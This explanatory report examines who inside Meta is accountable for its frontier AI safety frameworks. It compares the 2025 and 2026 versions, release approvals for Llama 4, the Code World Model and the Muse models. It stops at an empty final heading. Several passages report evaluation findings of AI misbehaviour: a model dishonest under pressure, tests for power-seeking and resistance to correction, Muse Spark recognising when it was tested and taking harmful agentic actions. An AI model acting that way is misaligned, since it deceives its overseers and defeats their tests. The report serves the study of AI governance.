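# Who decides at Meta: internal accountability for its Frontier AI Framework

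## What did Meta promise in Seoul about internal accountability?

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also develops large AI models. In May 2024 it and fifteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), eight promises about how they would handle the most severe risks of their most capable models. Most of the promises concern tests, limits and safeguards. Commitment VI concerns who inside the company is responsible for keeping the other promises and what resources they have to do it. Whether Meta has kept this commitment depends on its exact wording, which leaves more open than it first appears to.

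Meta made its promise at the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom on 21 and 22 May 2024. Most of the meetings took place online, according to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), by the law firm Freshfields. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the first sixteen signatories. Nine were American: Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, appeared on the official list on 7 February 2025.

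It is hard to tell what Meta had in mind when it signed. In the UK government's release, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, talked about Llama 3, open-source safety tools and the value of "democratizing access" to AI, but did not mention governance inside the company.

### Voluntary promises with one deadline

The Seoul commitments are voluntary. The host governments, the UK and the Republic of Korea, say so in the published text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which includes no inspection regime or penalties. A company that breaks a commitment therefore risks little beyond criticism. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on advanced AI, welcomed the agreement on the day but said that regulation would have to accompany it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, likewise argued that voluntary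 commitments can create a floor for agreement on safety measures without replacing regulation. California's Senate Bill 53, which the research non-profit METR quotes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework of this kind.

One of the promises had a deadline. Each company undertook to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework (the 2025 framework) a week earlier, on 3 February, and its newsroom post (Meta, 2025) presented the document as a guide to its release decisions, in keeping with what it had promised in Seoul. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve published frameworks among the twenty companies, and its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*,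 listed six signatories with none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Political interest had also shifted. Wilhelm (2025), in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, observed that discussion in Paris focused more on AI's benefits than its risks, and treated the future of the Seoul goals as an open question.

### Commitment VI, taken apart

Commitment VI refers back to the five before it. Under Commitment I, a company assesses the risks of a frontier model across its life, including before deployment. Under Commitment II, it sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Commitment III covers how it will find and apply safeguards that keep risk within those thresholds, and Commitment IV covers what it will do if a model reaches them, which in the extreme means not developing or deploying the model. Under Commitment V, it keeps investing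 in its ability to do all this. The promises apply only to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and nobody outside the company is assigned to decide which of its models qualify.

In a single sentence on accountability, signatories then promise to adhere to I to V, "including by developing and continuously reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks" and by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so". This creates four tests, and a company could pass some and fail others.

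The first is that a governance framework exists. "Internal" refers to the arrangement by which a company holds its own staff to account, which is separate from its public document about severe risks, even if the document describes that arrangement. A company could have thorough internal rules and publish little about them, or publish a long document with few internal rules to support it.

The company must also review that framework continuously. The signatories didn't agree on an interval, so it is unclear whether an annual review would be enough, given how fast the models change. A new dated version shows that somebody went back to the document. But a review that ends in no change leaves no public trace, so a long gap between versions is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks.

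Roles and responsibilities are the core of the commitment. A role is a post, and a responsibility is a task that comes with it, such as signing off a risk assessment or stopping a launch. To assign them usefully, a company has to decide which person or body must carry out each step in Commitments I to V. A committee can also hold a responsibility, but a common problem is that no one is accountable when its decision goes wrong, because no single member made it.

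The promise of sufficient resources is the hardest to assess. "To do so" refers to Commitments I to V, so "sufficient" means enough to carry out the risk assessments and safeguards promised there. An outsider would want to know how many people test for dangerous capabilities, how much computing power they get, and whether launch schedules leave them time to finish. The text sets no minimum for any of these.

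Commitment VI is hard to judge mainly because it is a promise to assign roles and doesn't mention publishing names or titles. A company would keep this part of the commitment if it gave a senior officer the power to block any release, wrote that power into the officer's job description, and told no one outside. To outsiders, it would look the same as a company that had never settled who decides and published equally little. A public framework without names or titles therefore doesn't show that Meta failed to assign anyone, and general references to senior people don't show that it assigned someone.

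A company can also publish more or less detail about who is accountable, by referring to an unnamed group, giving the title of a post, or naming the person who holds it. For most purposes a title is enough, since a journalist, regulator or shareholder can find out who holds the post and question that person, which they can't do with an unnamed group. Broad surveys of the frameworks can miss this difference. METR found accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks it studied, including Meta's, but it counted stated intentions to set up oversight, so a titled officer and an unnamed committee would both have counted.

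### What outsiders may expect to see

In Commitment VII, the companies promise "public transparency on the implementation of the above (I-VI)", which includes the promise to assign roles. But a company may withhold information insofar as publishing it "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information". At least for commercial information, this exemption applies only where the disclosure would be out of proportion to the benefit to society.

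The exemption is easy to accept for some information. Publishing exactly how a model helped testers with a pathogen would increase risk, as would listing weak points in the security around unreleased models. A safety team's budget might well be commercially sensitive. The exemption is much harder to justify for the title of the officer who approves a release, because it is hard to see how an attacker or competitor would gain from knowing it. A company that assigns roles but does not disclose even the titles could therefore satisfy Commitment VI and still fall short on VII.

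The signatories said that they should still share more detailed information that they withhold from the public with "trusted actors", including their home governments, as appropriate. Meta's home government is that of the United States. If Meta has given US officials a fuller account of its internal governance than it has published, outsiders cannot see it.

In Commitment VIII, companies promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their safety framework and their adherence to it. Because of the words "if at all", a company could keep this promise by explaining that no outsider takes part. Under the preamble, the companies may change their approach, but they undertake to disclose such changes in public updates and give their reasons, which is more useful for following Meta over time.

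### The terms of a release decision

A safety framework is a company's protocol for keeping the risks of its strongest models at an acceptable level. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Meta, dates the first frameworks to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs. A simple framework might commit a company to test whether each new model gives help with biological weapons, and to withhold any model that does until the company has fixed the problem.

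Meta uses "risk threshold" to mean the level it assigns to a model, which determines what Meta may do with the model. The levels are moderate, high and critical. For example, under the 2025 framework Meta would rate a model high if it would significantly help a small group of unskilled people through a complex biological procedure of the kind a weapon requires. Meta would not release that model until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate.

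"Significantly" in that example refers to uplift, which is how much a model improves someone's ability to carry out a harmful task compared with the tools they already have. Researchers can measure uplift by giving one group the model and a control group only textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. If, in an invented example, 30 of 100 novices with the model produce a workable plan, against 20 of 100 without it, the uplift is ten percentage points. No formula settles whether ten points is significant, and Meta (2025) conceded in its framework that the science of evaluation could not yet provide definitive numbers for uplift. Somebody therefore has to make a judgement, which is a large part of why it matters who decides.

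Residual risk is the risk that remains after a company has applied its safeguards. For example, a chatbot might be able to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Its developer trains it to refuse and filters its answers, but testers find that a cleverly rephrased question still gets through one time in fifty. The residual risk is the harm those remaining answers could cause. In Commitment IV, companies promised to go ahead with a model only if they assess that its residual risk would stay below their thresholds.

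In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta announced two such releases, Llama 4 Scout with 109 billion parameters and Llama 4 Maverick with 400 billion, and invited anyone to download them from its own site or from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

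If a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can correct a mistaken approval by adding a filter, banning a user or switching the model off. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer no longer controls those copies, and nobody can recall them. Meta offered protective tools alongside Llama 4, including a program that screens questions and answers for harmful content, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave out these tools and retrain the model to refuse less. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026 (the 2026 framework), Meta therefore commits to considering adversaries who can alter an open-weight model through further training.

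Meta fairly argues that open release lets independent researchers assess a model's capabilities for themselves. But those researchers mostly start work after the release, when a bad result can inform later decisions but can't reverse the one already made. Internal approval is therefore Meta's last chance to prevent harm from an open-weight model, and whoever gives it carries more responsibility than their counterpart at a company that doesn't release its weights.

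### Timeline

- **May 2024:** Meta and fifteen other companies sign the Seoul commitments on the 21st.
- **February 2025:** Meta publishes the 2025 framework on the 3rd. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, launches the Seoul Tracker, a public report card on the signatories.
- **April 2025:** Meta releases Llama 4 Scout and Maverick with open weights on the 5th.
- **June to August 2025:** On 30 June Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gathers its AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs and appoints Alexandr Wang as the company's first chief AI officer, as Fortune (2025) reported. The post did not exist when Meta signed in Seoul or released Llama 4. Wang leads a further reshuffle in August, according to Fortune (2025).
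- **April 2026:** Meta replaces the 2025 framework with the 2026 framework, dated the 7th, which gives the titles of two responsible officers. A day later, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta presents it together with a safety report on a new model, Muse Spark, the first since Wang's arrival, as Kahn (2026) noted in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*.

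## Who decides on a release under the 2025 framework, and do the records show it?

In the 2025 framework, Meta left the final decision on a release to "a leadership team" and did not say who belongs to it. It described the steps before that decision more fully. Suppose, for example, that Meta is planning a model that it expects to be unusually good at writing code and wants to publish the weights.

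### From plan to approval

The process starts before training, when staff discuss what the model should be able to do, how people will use it, what benefits they expect and how much computing power it needs. They then choose a "reference class" of comparable models, from Meta and elsewhere, to track the new one against. If they think it may go well beyond the current frontier, they also carry out threat modelling, working out how somebody could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Outside experts join these exercises "where relevant". Meta does not specify which staff do the planning, referring to them only as "we".

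Threat modelling produces threat scenarios, each covering an essential part of the route to one of six catastrophic outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For the coding model, an obvious scenario is an automated attack that takes over a fully patched corporate network from start to finish, quickly or for much less than criminals charge for the service. The model would need, among other capabilities, to solve complex hacking exercises as reliably as a professional.

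Once an early version of the model exists, evaluators test it for the capabilities the scenarios require. If it lacks them, training continues and the evaluators keep monitoring it. If it has them, they test whether it could enable the scenario, using methods such as uplift studies and red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. A separate risk assessment records the risks, the safeguards and the residual risk. Meta listed engineering, product management, compliance and privacy, legal and policy as disciplines that "could" take part, along with "company leaders from multiple disciplines". It did not say that any of these people can stop the work. Their findings "might prompt discussions" in a centralised review. Meta said it uses this review to keep "senior decision-makers" involved from start to finish.

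As the release approaches, the "relevant research and/or product teams" review the residual risk. These teams probably include people who built the model or want to launch it. A "multidisciplinary team of reviewers", which is more likely to be independent of the project, joins them only "as needed", and Meta did not say who decides when it is needed.

The leadership team can then request more testing or information, require more safeguards or improvements, or approve the release. Refusal is not a listed option. The team can still hold a model back indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more tests or safeguards, and Meta's thresholds rule out releasing a high-risk model in any case. But a delay, unlike a refusal, can continue without anyone making a decision they have to defend to colleagues.

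### Why it matters who these people are

Meta set no numerical limits, so its decisions depend on judgement at several points. It has no fixed set of tests for every model, so somebody must choose the tests and then judge whether the model performed well enough on them to be dangerous. A footnote leaves that second judgement to "expert deliberation". The line between moderate and high risk depends on whether uplift is "significant", and another footnote leaves the final assessment to "senior-level decision-makers". Below the critical level, Meta also weighs a model's benefits when deciding how to release it, but it gave no rule for how much benefit can justify how much risk.

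It is also unclear how many groups make these judgements. Meta refers to "company leaders", "senior decision-makers", "senior-level decision-makers" and "a leadership team", which could be one group or four. Its description of the process does not exclude an executive responsible for launching a model on time from the body that determines whether the model's uplift is significant.

A similar problem arises with the most dangerous models. Meta rates a model critical if safeguards can't deal with the risk and the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that model. Meta then pauses development and looks for other barriers that would still prevent the catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds a threat scenario for that barrier to the framework and retests the model, which can then move down to high.

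For example, a model might be able to guide unskilled people through producing a dangerous pathogen but not through spreading it. Meta could add a scenario about spreading it, find that the model is no help there, and rate the model high instead of critical, which would block release but not stop development. This makes some sense, since completing one step towards a catastrophe isn't the same as causing it. But Meta did not say who approves adding the scenario. Whoever does would be changing the rule after seeing the result, and might also want development to resume.

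### What Meta left out

The main text of the framework gave no job title for anyone involved in a release, named no committee and gave Meta's board of directors no role. It did not mention a budget or internal audit, in which staff outside a team check whether it followed the rules. It also did not describe a way for employees to object to a decision or report a breach, or set an interval for reviewing the framework. Some of these may still exist, since Meta called the framework "one component of our wider AI governance program" and has not published the rest.

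The 2025 framework clearly passes one of the four tests in Commitment VI, the existence of a governance framework. Meta described a process with stages, a central review and a point of decision.

The evidence that Meta continuously reviewed the framework is mixed. Meta wrote that it expected to update the framework as the technology and its understanding of the risks developed, but it set no date and assigned nobody to do it. The next version came fourteen months later, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone reviewed the document in between.

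Meta gets partial credit for roles and responsibilities because it reserved approval for a leadership team, which is more than a general statement that it takes safety seriously. But a reader can't match any step to a particular job, and several participants are optional. Meta published nothing about resources that an outsider could assess.

### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Maverick two months after it published the framework, so the release was an early chance to show the process at work. In the launch post, Meta described its safeguards at some length, including filtering the training data, further safety training, and an automated system called GOAT. GOAT simulates a moderately skilled attacker over several turns of conversation so that human testers can concentrate on newer kinds of attack. Meta also said it aimed to mitigate "the most severe risks". But the post did not mention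 the framework, give a risk threshold for either model, or identify anyone who had approved the release.

A model card, the technical summary published with a model, is a more natural place for such details. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' documents, quotes the Llama 4 card's passage on critical risks, where Meta wrote that it had worked early with subject-matter experts and paid extra attention to three areas: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials; child safety; and help with cyberattacks. These only partly match the framework, which covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons but not child safety or nuclear materials. In the quoted passage, Meta doesn't give a threshold or name an approver.

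It is also hard to check how Meta tested the models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared developers' tests in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It described the card's account of cyber testing as having "minimal details" and no quantitative results. For another developer, the institute could list the number of challenges in each category, including 15 on attacking websites and 22 on cryptography. Meta did publish precise figures on other subjects. According to the card, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, training took 7.38 million hours of processor time and caused emissions of 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent.

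None of this proves that Meta skipped its own process. In the framework, Meta said it planned to keep sharing "relevant information" through model cards and research papers, but it did not promise to publish a model's threshold or the name of whoever approved it. Readers have to infer that Meta, if it applied the framework to Llama 4, rated both models moderate, because it allows a release only at that level.

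### Did the framework cover Llama 4 at all?

Meta might also answer that Llama 4 fell outside the framework. In the introduction, Meta wrote that the framework covers models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, which is also how the Seoul commitments define frontier AI. But in the appendix, Meta defined frontier AI as models that "exceed" those capabilities. Under the appendix's definition, Meta would not have to apply the framework before releasing a model that only matched the most advanced ones.

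At the launch, Meta said that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on many benchmarks and was comparable to the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 on reasoning and coding. To compare against GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro, it used a different model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which has nearly two trillion parameters and was still in training. This suggests that Meta did not consider Maverick one of the very strongest models. If so, Maverick would not meet the "exceed" definition, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it met the broader one.

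The framework is more likely to cover Behemoth, since Meta reported that the model outperformed those three rivals on several science and mathematics benchmarks. The framework applies to development as well as release, so it could have covered Behemoth during training. Meta gave no threshold for Behemoth in the post either.

### The Code World Model

A few months later, Meta published much more about a smaller model, the Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters and is not part of the Llama family. Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) built it to study whether a model writes better code if it also learns what code does when it runs. In the technical report *CWM* (2025), dated 29 September, FAIR's CodeGen team released the weights under a noncommercial research licence. The team stated that the model was within the framework's "moderate" threshold and directed readers to a separate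 preparedness report, where Meta describes the catastrophic-risk tests and explains why it released the model.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is evidence of how Meta worked under the 2025 framework, although the copy on the preprint server arXiv is dated 11 May 2026, about five weeks after Meta replaced that framework. The assessment was made for the original release in September 2025. The report applies the 2025 framework's thresholds, and its reference list gives 18 September 2025 as the date the framework was consulted.

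The assessors compared the model with three open-weight models that anyone could already download: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder from the Chinese company Alibaba, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In the hacking tests, each model had ten attempts at a challenge, with fifteen minutes for each, and one success was enough. The biology tests included questions about troubleshooting virology experiments and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Some of the results in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* were as follows:

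| Test | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges solved, out of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Hack The Box practice machines fully compromised, out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta's own software exploitation challenges solved, out of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Virology troubleshooting, correct answers | 23.8% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 40.7% |
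| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, correct answers | 17.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 25.0% |

The assessors based the "moderate" rating on their conclusion that releasing the model was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risks. The figures support that conclusion reasonably well, since at least one freely available model did as well or better on every test in the table. The method also fits the framework, which includes existing AI models in the baseline for uplift.

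Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had released without publishing a threshold, became part of the standard for judging Meta's next model. If every new release only has to be no worse than earlier ones, a mistaken approval makes later approvals easier.

The assessors also designed their tests around only four of the framework's six catastrophic outcomes, leaving out large-scale automated fraud and the development of novel biological weapons. They gave the models only basic tools in the hacking tests, which they acknowledged might understate what the models could do. They did not try retraining the model to be more harmful, although anyone who downloads the weights can do so. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* acknowledges this and states an intention to explore such retraining in future.

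Some of their findings did not affect the rating. On a test that pressures models to contradict what they know, the Code World Model scored 44.8% for honesty, judged on its final answers, compared with 87.3% for gpt-oss-120b. The 2025 framework has no threshold for dishonesty, so no score on this test could have blocked the release under its rules. The team also tested for power-seeking and resistance to correction. It reported no concerning findings but withheld the results because it considered the research too immature to interpret.

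The report also weakens the argument that Llama 4 was outside the framework. *CWM* says the FAIR team had the model assessed because of its "competitive performance", which is a much lower bar than exceeding the world's most advanced models. If a 32-billion-parameter research model warranted an assessment, it is hard to see why Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and is used in Meta's consumer products, did not warrant a published one. Meta could reply that it went further than its framework required, or that its practice had improved since April. Either would be to its credit, but outsiders would still not know what happened with Llama 4.

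The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* is a good record of who did the work. Its named authors are two groups, the Preparedness Team at Meta Superintelligence Labs and the AI Security Team. It lists two dozen contributors, with most of the core ones listed by the risk area they worked on, and gives the email address of Summer Yue, one of the senior authors, for questions. The people who assessed the model were largely different from those who built it, with one name on both lists. This separation is useful, and the framework did not explicitly require it.

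The report is less clear about who decided. After summarising their findings, the assessors wrote, "We therefore release it as an open-weight model." They may have had the authority to approve the release themselves, or they may have been announcing a decision by the leadership team described in the framework. They did not mention that team or say who had approved the release.

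## What changed when Meta named responsible officers in 2026?

In April 2026 Meta replaced the unnamed "leadership team" with two posts. Under the 2026 framework, the Director of Alignment and Risk carries out risk assessments, supervised by the Chief AI Officer, who also approves deployment. Outsiders now know which two offices to ask about a release, which they did not know for Llama 4. It is less clear whether anyone could stop a release that the Chief AI Officer wanted.

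### The officers and the people around them

Meta puts the Chief AI Officer in charge of designing and running the whole process of evaluation and mitigation. The Director is responsible for risk assessments and safeguards, preparedness reports, updates to the framework, and reports on the risks of models that Meta uses internally. The two officers together assign a model's risk threshold before safeguards, which determines what Meta has to do before it can consider a release.

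Much of the 2025 process is unchanged, including the review of residual risk before the decision. The two officers have the same options the leadership team had, which still do not include refusal.

Meta also refers to a "Lines of Defense" model, a way of organising risk management that is common in banks. Usually, the first line is the teams that make a product, who manage the risks they create. The second line, a compliance or risk department, sets rules and challenges the first. The third, internal audit, checks whether the other two did their jobs. For an AI model, the first line might be the researchers who train it, the second might be a risk team that can dispute their test results, and the third might be auditors who later check what happened to those disputes. Meta does not say how many lines it has or which teams belong to each. The Director's title suggests a second-line job, but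 a Director who works under the head of the lab that builds the models is closer to the first line.

Meta also requires every new launch to go through a risk review, which must show that the risks are sufficiently mitigated and verify that the safeguards are in place. An "internal governance function" periodically reviews risk management and oversees product teams' compliance. The board of directors oversees "product and regulatory compliance".

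Any of these could catch a mistake by the two officers. But Meta does not say who runs the launch review or whether that person can block a model. The board's role is also narrow, because a release can comply with every regulation and still be unwise. The accountability section doesn't require anyone to tell the board that a model was rated high before safeguards, so the directors could fulfill the role Meta describes without ever discussing such a model.

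Set against the four tests in Commitment VI, the two versions compare as follows:

| Test | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| A governance framework exists | Stages, a central review and a point of decision | The same stages, plus a section on accountability that covers the board and breach reporting |
| Continuous review | Updates expected, with no date and nobody assigned | Review at least once a year, with the Director responsible for updates |
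| Roles and responsibilities | "A leadership team", with no job titles | Two titled officers with listed duties |
| Sufficient resources | No promise | The Chief AI Officer must ensure that the Director has enough staff, money and computing power |

*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (METR, 2025) outlines what a hypothetical developer's framework might contain, with separate headings for defining responsibilities and allocating resources. Meta now has material for both, which is a substantial change.

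The first annual review falls due by April 2027. Meta was still citing version 2 in July 2026.

### Who has the last word?

The framework is inconsistent about who approves a release. Meta writes in its description of the decision stage that the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director will decide whether to approve a model, but it writes in the accountability section that deployment happens "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer". Only the first wording would allow the Director to release a model alone.

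The stricter wording probably applies, since the passage on decisions refers readers to the accountability section. Alternatively, Meta may have meant that the Director can approve minor releases on the Chief AI Officer's behalf. Either arrangement would be workable, but Meta's staff shouldn't have to compare two paragraphs to settle a disagreement about a launch.

The more serious gap is that Meta gives no rule for resolving a disagreement between the officers. If the Director wanted another month of tests and the Chief AI Officer wanted to launch on Monday, the Director might be able to delay the launch by refusing to agree to a rating, because the two assign the risk threshold together. But the Chief AI Officer supervises the Director, and Meta describes no appeal to the chief executive or the board.

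Meta is also vague about who decides whether to continue developing a critical model. Development may continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". In the rules for the critical threshold, the officers' only stated role is to oversee access to the model's weights, and Meta does not say which of them judges what is acceptable.

### The people in the posts

Alexandr Wang, the Chief AI Officer, also leads Meta Superintelligence Labs. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) identified that lab as the maker of Muse Spark, the first model Meta released under the new framework. In September, Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) said the company's latest models were developed under Wang. Wang is therefore responsible for both building models and approving them. Meta's official biography, *Alexandr Wang*,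 describes his job as leading the lab and driving AI strategy, and does not mention risk.

It is harder to establish who has held the Director's post. The framework's accountability section and Meta's reports on the Muse models give only the title. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete* mentions the lab's "director of alignment", which may be the same job. The preparedness reports list contacts: Summer Yue in April 2026, Yue and Nathaniel Li in June, and Li alone in July. But a report's contact isn't necessarily the responsible officer. Without a name, outsiders can't judge whether the Director has the experience or standing to contradict Wang.

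### One executive or an independent check

There is a good case for giving the decision to one executive. Unlike the members of an unnamed team, Wang could not plausibly say that somebody else decided. Wang also heads the lab, and so can postpone a launch and move engineers and computing power to the problem the same day testers find that a filter fails. A reviewer elsewhere in the company would have to ask for all of that, and would probably depend on the lab's own staff to explain the test results.

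But the same executive is hurt by every delay. Meta set up the lab to catch up with its rivals, and Bloomberg reported that the company's shares jumped 6% on the day Muse Spark came out. Under that pressure, an honest person can come to see an ambiguous test result as reassuring. This matters most for judgements that no rule settles. The Director, whose career depends partly on Wang, is poorly placed to correct them.

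Meta could add an independent check while leaving approval with the Chief AI Officer. Someone outside the lab, reporting to the board, could have the power to block the release of any model that was high risk before safeguards. This person might be too cautious, since they would be blamed for a disaster but get little credit for a good launch. Meta might reasonably decide that this drawback outweighs the benefit for a closed model like Muse Spark. The case for an independent check is much stronger for an open-weight release, which the 2026 framework also covers, because Meta could not reverse it.

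The plans for reporting breaches have a similar weakness. Meta already had a whistleblower policy in April 2026, and was developing a protocol for reporting violations of the framework and catastrophic dangers to the public. It would let employees report anonymously, give them regular updates and protect them from retaliation. But every report would ultimately go to the internal governance function, the Director and the Chief AI Officer. An employee's complaint that Wang had improperly approved a model would therefore go to Wang, among others. In a small team, the details might identify the employee even if the complaint was anonymous.

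### Less room for judgement in places

The officers have less discretion than the 2025 leadership team did, because Meta now sets some numerical thresholds. In cybersecurity, evaluators start with simple hacking challenges and allow the model ten attempts at each. If it solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and will not deploy it until evaluators have tried it on harder, more realistic attacks. Breaking into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, for example, would confirm the high rating.

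Meta gives an example of what its safeguards against biological risks must achieve. On BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses to give information that could help with biological weapons, at least 80% of responses must be refusals or otherwise safe. Under adversarial attack, the minimum is 40%. Meta also withholds some of the tests it uses to set thresholds from the teams that train the model, so that they can't train it to pass.

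These rules make it harder to approve a model without careful review, but they don't fully define when a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, the criterion for rating it high risk.

### Did California's law prompt the change?

California's SB 53 may explain part of the new text. The Act requires large developers to describe their internal governance practices in a published framework and to review that framework at least once a year. The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, adds that developers must report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Meta's 2026 framework has provisions on all four subjects.

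The overlap suggests that Meta wrote the document with the law in mind, but there is no direct evidence. In its April announcement, Meta didn't mention any law and presented the update as a response to more capable models. The Act also leaves companies considerable freedom. CMS notes that the Act doesn't explicitly prohibit releasing a model with catastrophic risks, and requires only that developers review their assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release it.

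### What the Muse reports say about who decided

In the framework, Meta promised that its preparedness reports would "detail our internal governance processes that recommended the model for deployment". It has since published the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, and the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a version that uses several agents to reason about a problem. It has also published the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Meta released Muse Wonder in October, and Pogorelec (2026) summarised its model card in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*.

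| Model | Threshold before safeguards | Threshold after safeguards | Account of who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (April) | High for chemical and biological risks; moderate or lower for cybersecurity and loss of control | Moderate or lower | Both officers were key decision-makers on the thresholds |
| Muse Spark Contemplating (June) | Same as Muse Spark | Moderate or lower | Both officers provided oversight |
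| Muse Spark 1.1 (July) | High for chemical and biological risks; high not ruled out for cybersecurity; moderate or lower for loss of control | Moderate or lower | No post or person mentioned |
| Muse Wonder (October) | High not ruled out for chemical and biological risks | Moderate or lower | Not covered in Pogorelec's summary |

The Muse Spark report has the fullest account. The two officers worked with the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams, and the review ended with agreement on the scope of the deployment and "sign-off on the risk threshold determinations". Meta does not say who approved the release itself, but Wang presumably did, because the framework requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The risk rating settles much of the release decision, since the framework allows deployment once residual risk is moderate or lower, but Meta still has to decide when to launch and whether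 to ask for more tests first.

The same report shows how much can depend on who makes the decision. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed, meaning the model often recognised that it was being tested. Meta's framework treats this as a capability that could contribute to a loss of control, because test results are unreliable if a model behaves well only when tested. Meta's researchers found that the awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them related to dangerous capabilities or launch decisions. On a separate test of misbehaviour by AI agents, Muse Spark took harmful actions at a rate of 47.7%, compared with zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

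Meta still rated the risk of losing control moderate or lower. That rating is defensible because Muse Spark was then available only inside Meta's own assistant, where it had little chance to act as an agent. But a more cautious officer might have asked for more tests, and readers can't tell whether anyone at Meta argued for them.

Releasing Muse Spark 1.1 was a bigger decision because Meta offered it to outside developers, who could build their own agents with it, and because it was much better at hacking. It solved 92.9% of the Cybench challenges on a single attempt, up from 65.4% for Muse Spark. Cybench is one of Meta's examples of a simple test, so that score was enough to trigger the provisional high rating. The harmful rate fell to 1.1% on the agent test where Muse Spark had done badly.

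Yet Meta wrote less about governance for this release than for the two before it. The governance section of the July report has three sentences, which cite the framework, state the thresholds and mention an earlier trial with a small group of outside users. The June report referred readers to the governance process for the original Muse Spark, but the July section does not, so it falls short of what Meta had promised three months earlier. Meta may redact trade secrets from these reports if it explains why, but the section gives no explanation. Meta had also already published the two job titles, so they can hardly be trade secrets.

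Meta also commits only loosely to when it will publish the reports, promising to do so "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". It announced the Muse Spark report on the day the model launched, but the report is dated 20 days later. Meta made Muse Wonder available to developers immediately (*Muse Wonder*, 2026), while Pogorelec quoted the company as saying that a full report with additional safety evaluations would be available "soon".

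### Enough people, money and computing power?

Meta's promise of resources is stronger than the one it made in Seoul. The Chief AI Officer must give the Director enough resources, explicitly including computing power, to carry out "state-of-the-art" risk assessment and mitigation. Including computing power is useful because a lab short of processors has to choose between testing its current model and training the next one. But Wang is responsible for both testing and training, and Meta doesn't say who would check that the Director gets enough.

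Meta has shown some signs of investment. The Muse Spark report is more than 150 pages long, and Meta drew on biosecurity consultants from organisations including Deloitte and SecureBio for the June report. Later that month, Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that Meta was hiring Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, the co-founders of an AI security company, and other members of their team. The hires add expertise but not independence, because they were to join Wang's lab to help secure AI agents.

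None of this gives outsiders a headcount, a budget, or a way to tell whether the testers had enough time before each launch. They could learn more from Meta's preparedness reports, because Meta also promised in the framework that these would describe the time and resources spent on evaluations.

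## How did the Midas Project and other assessors judge Meta?

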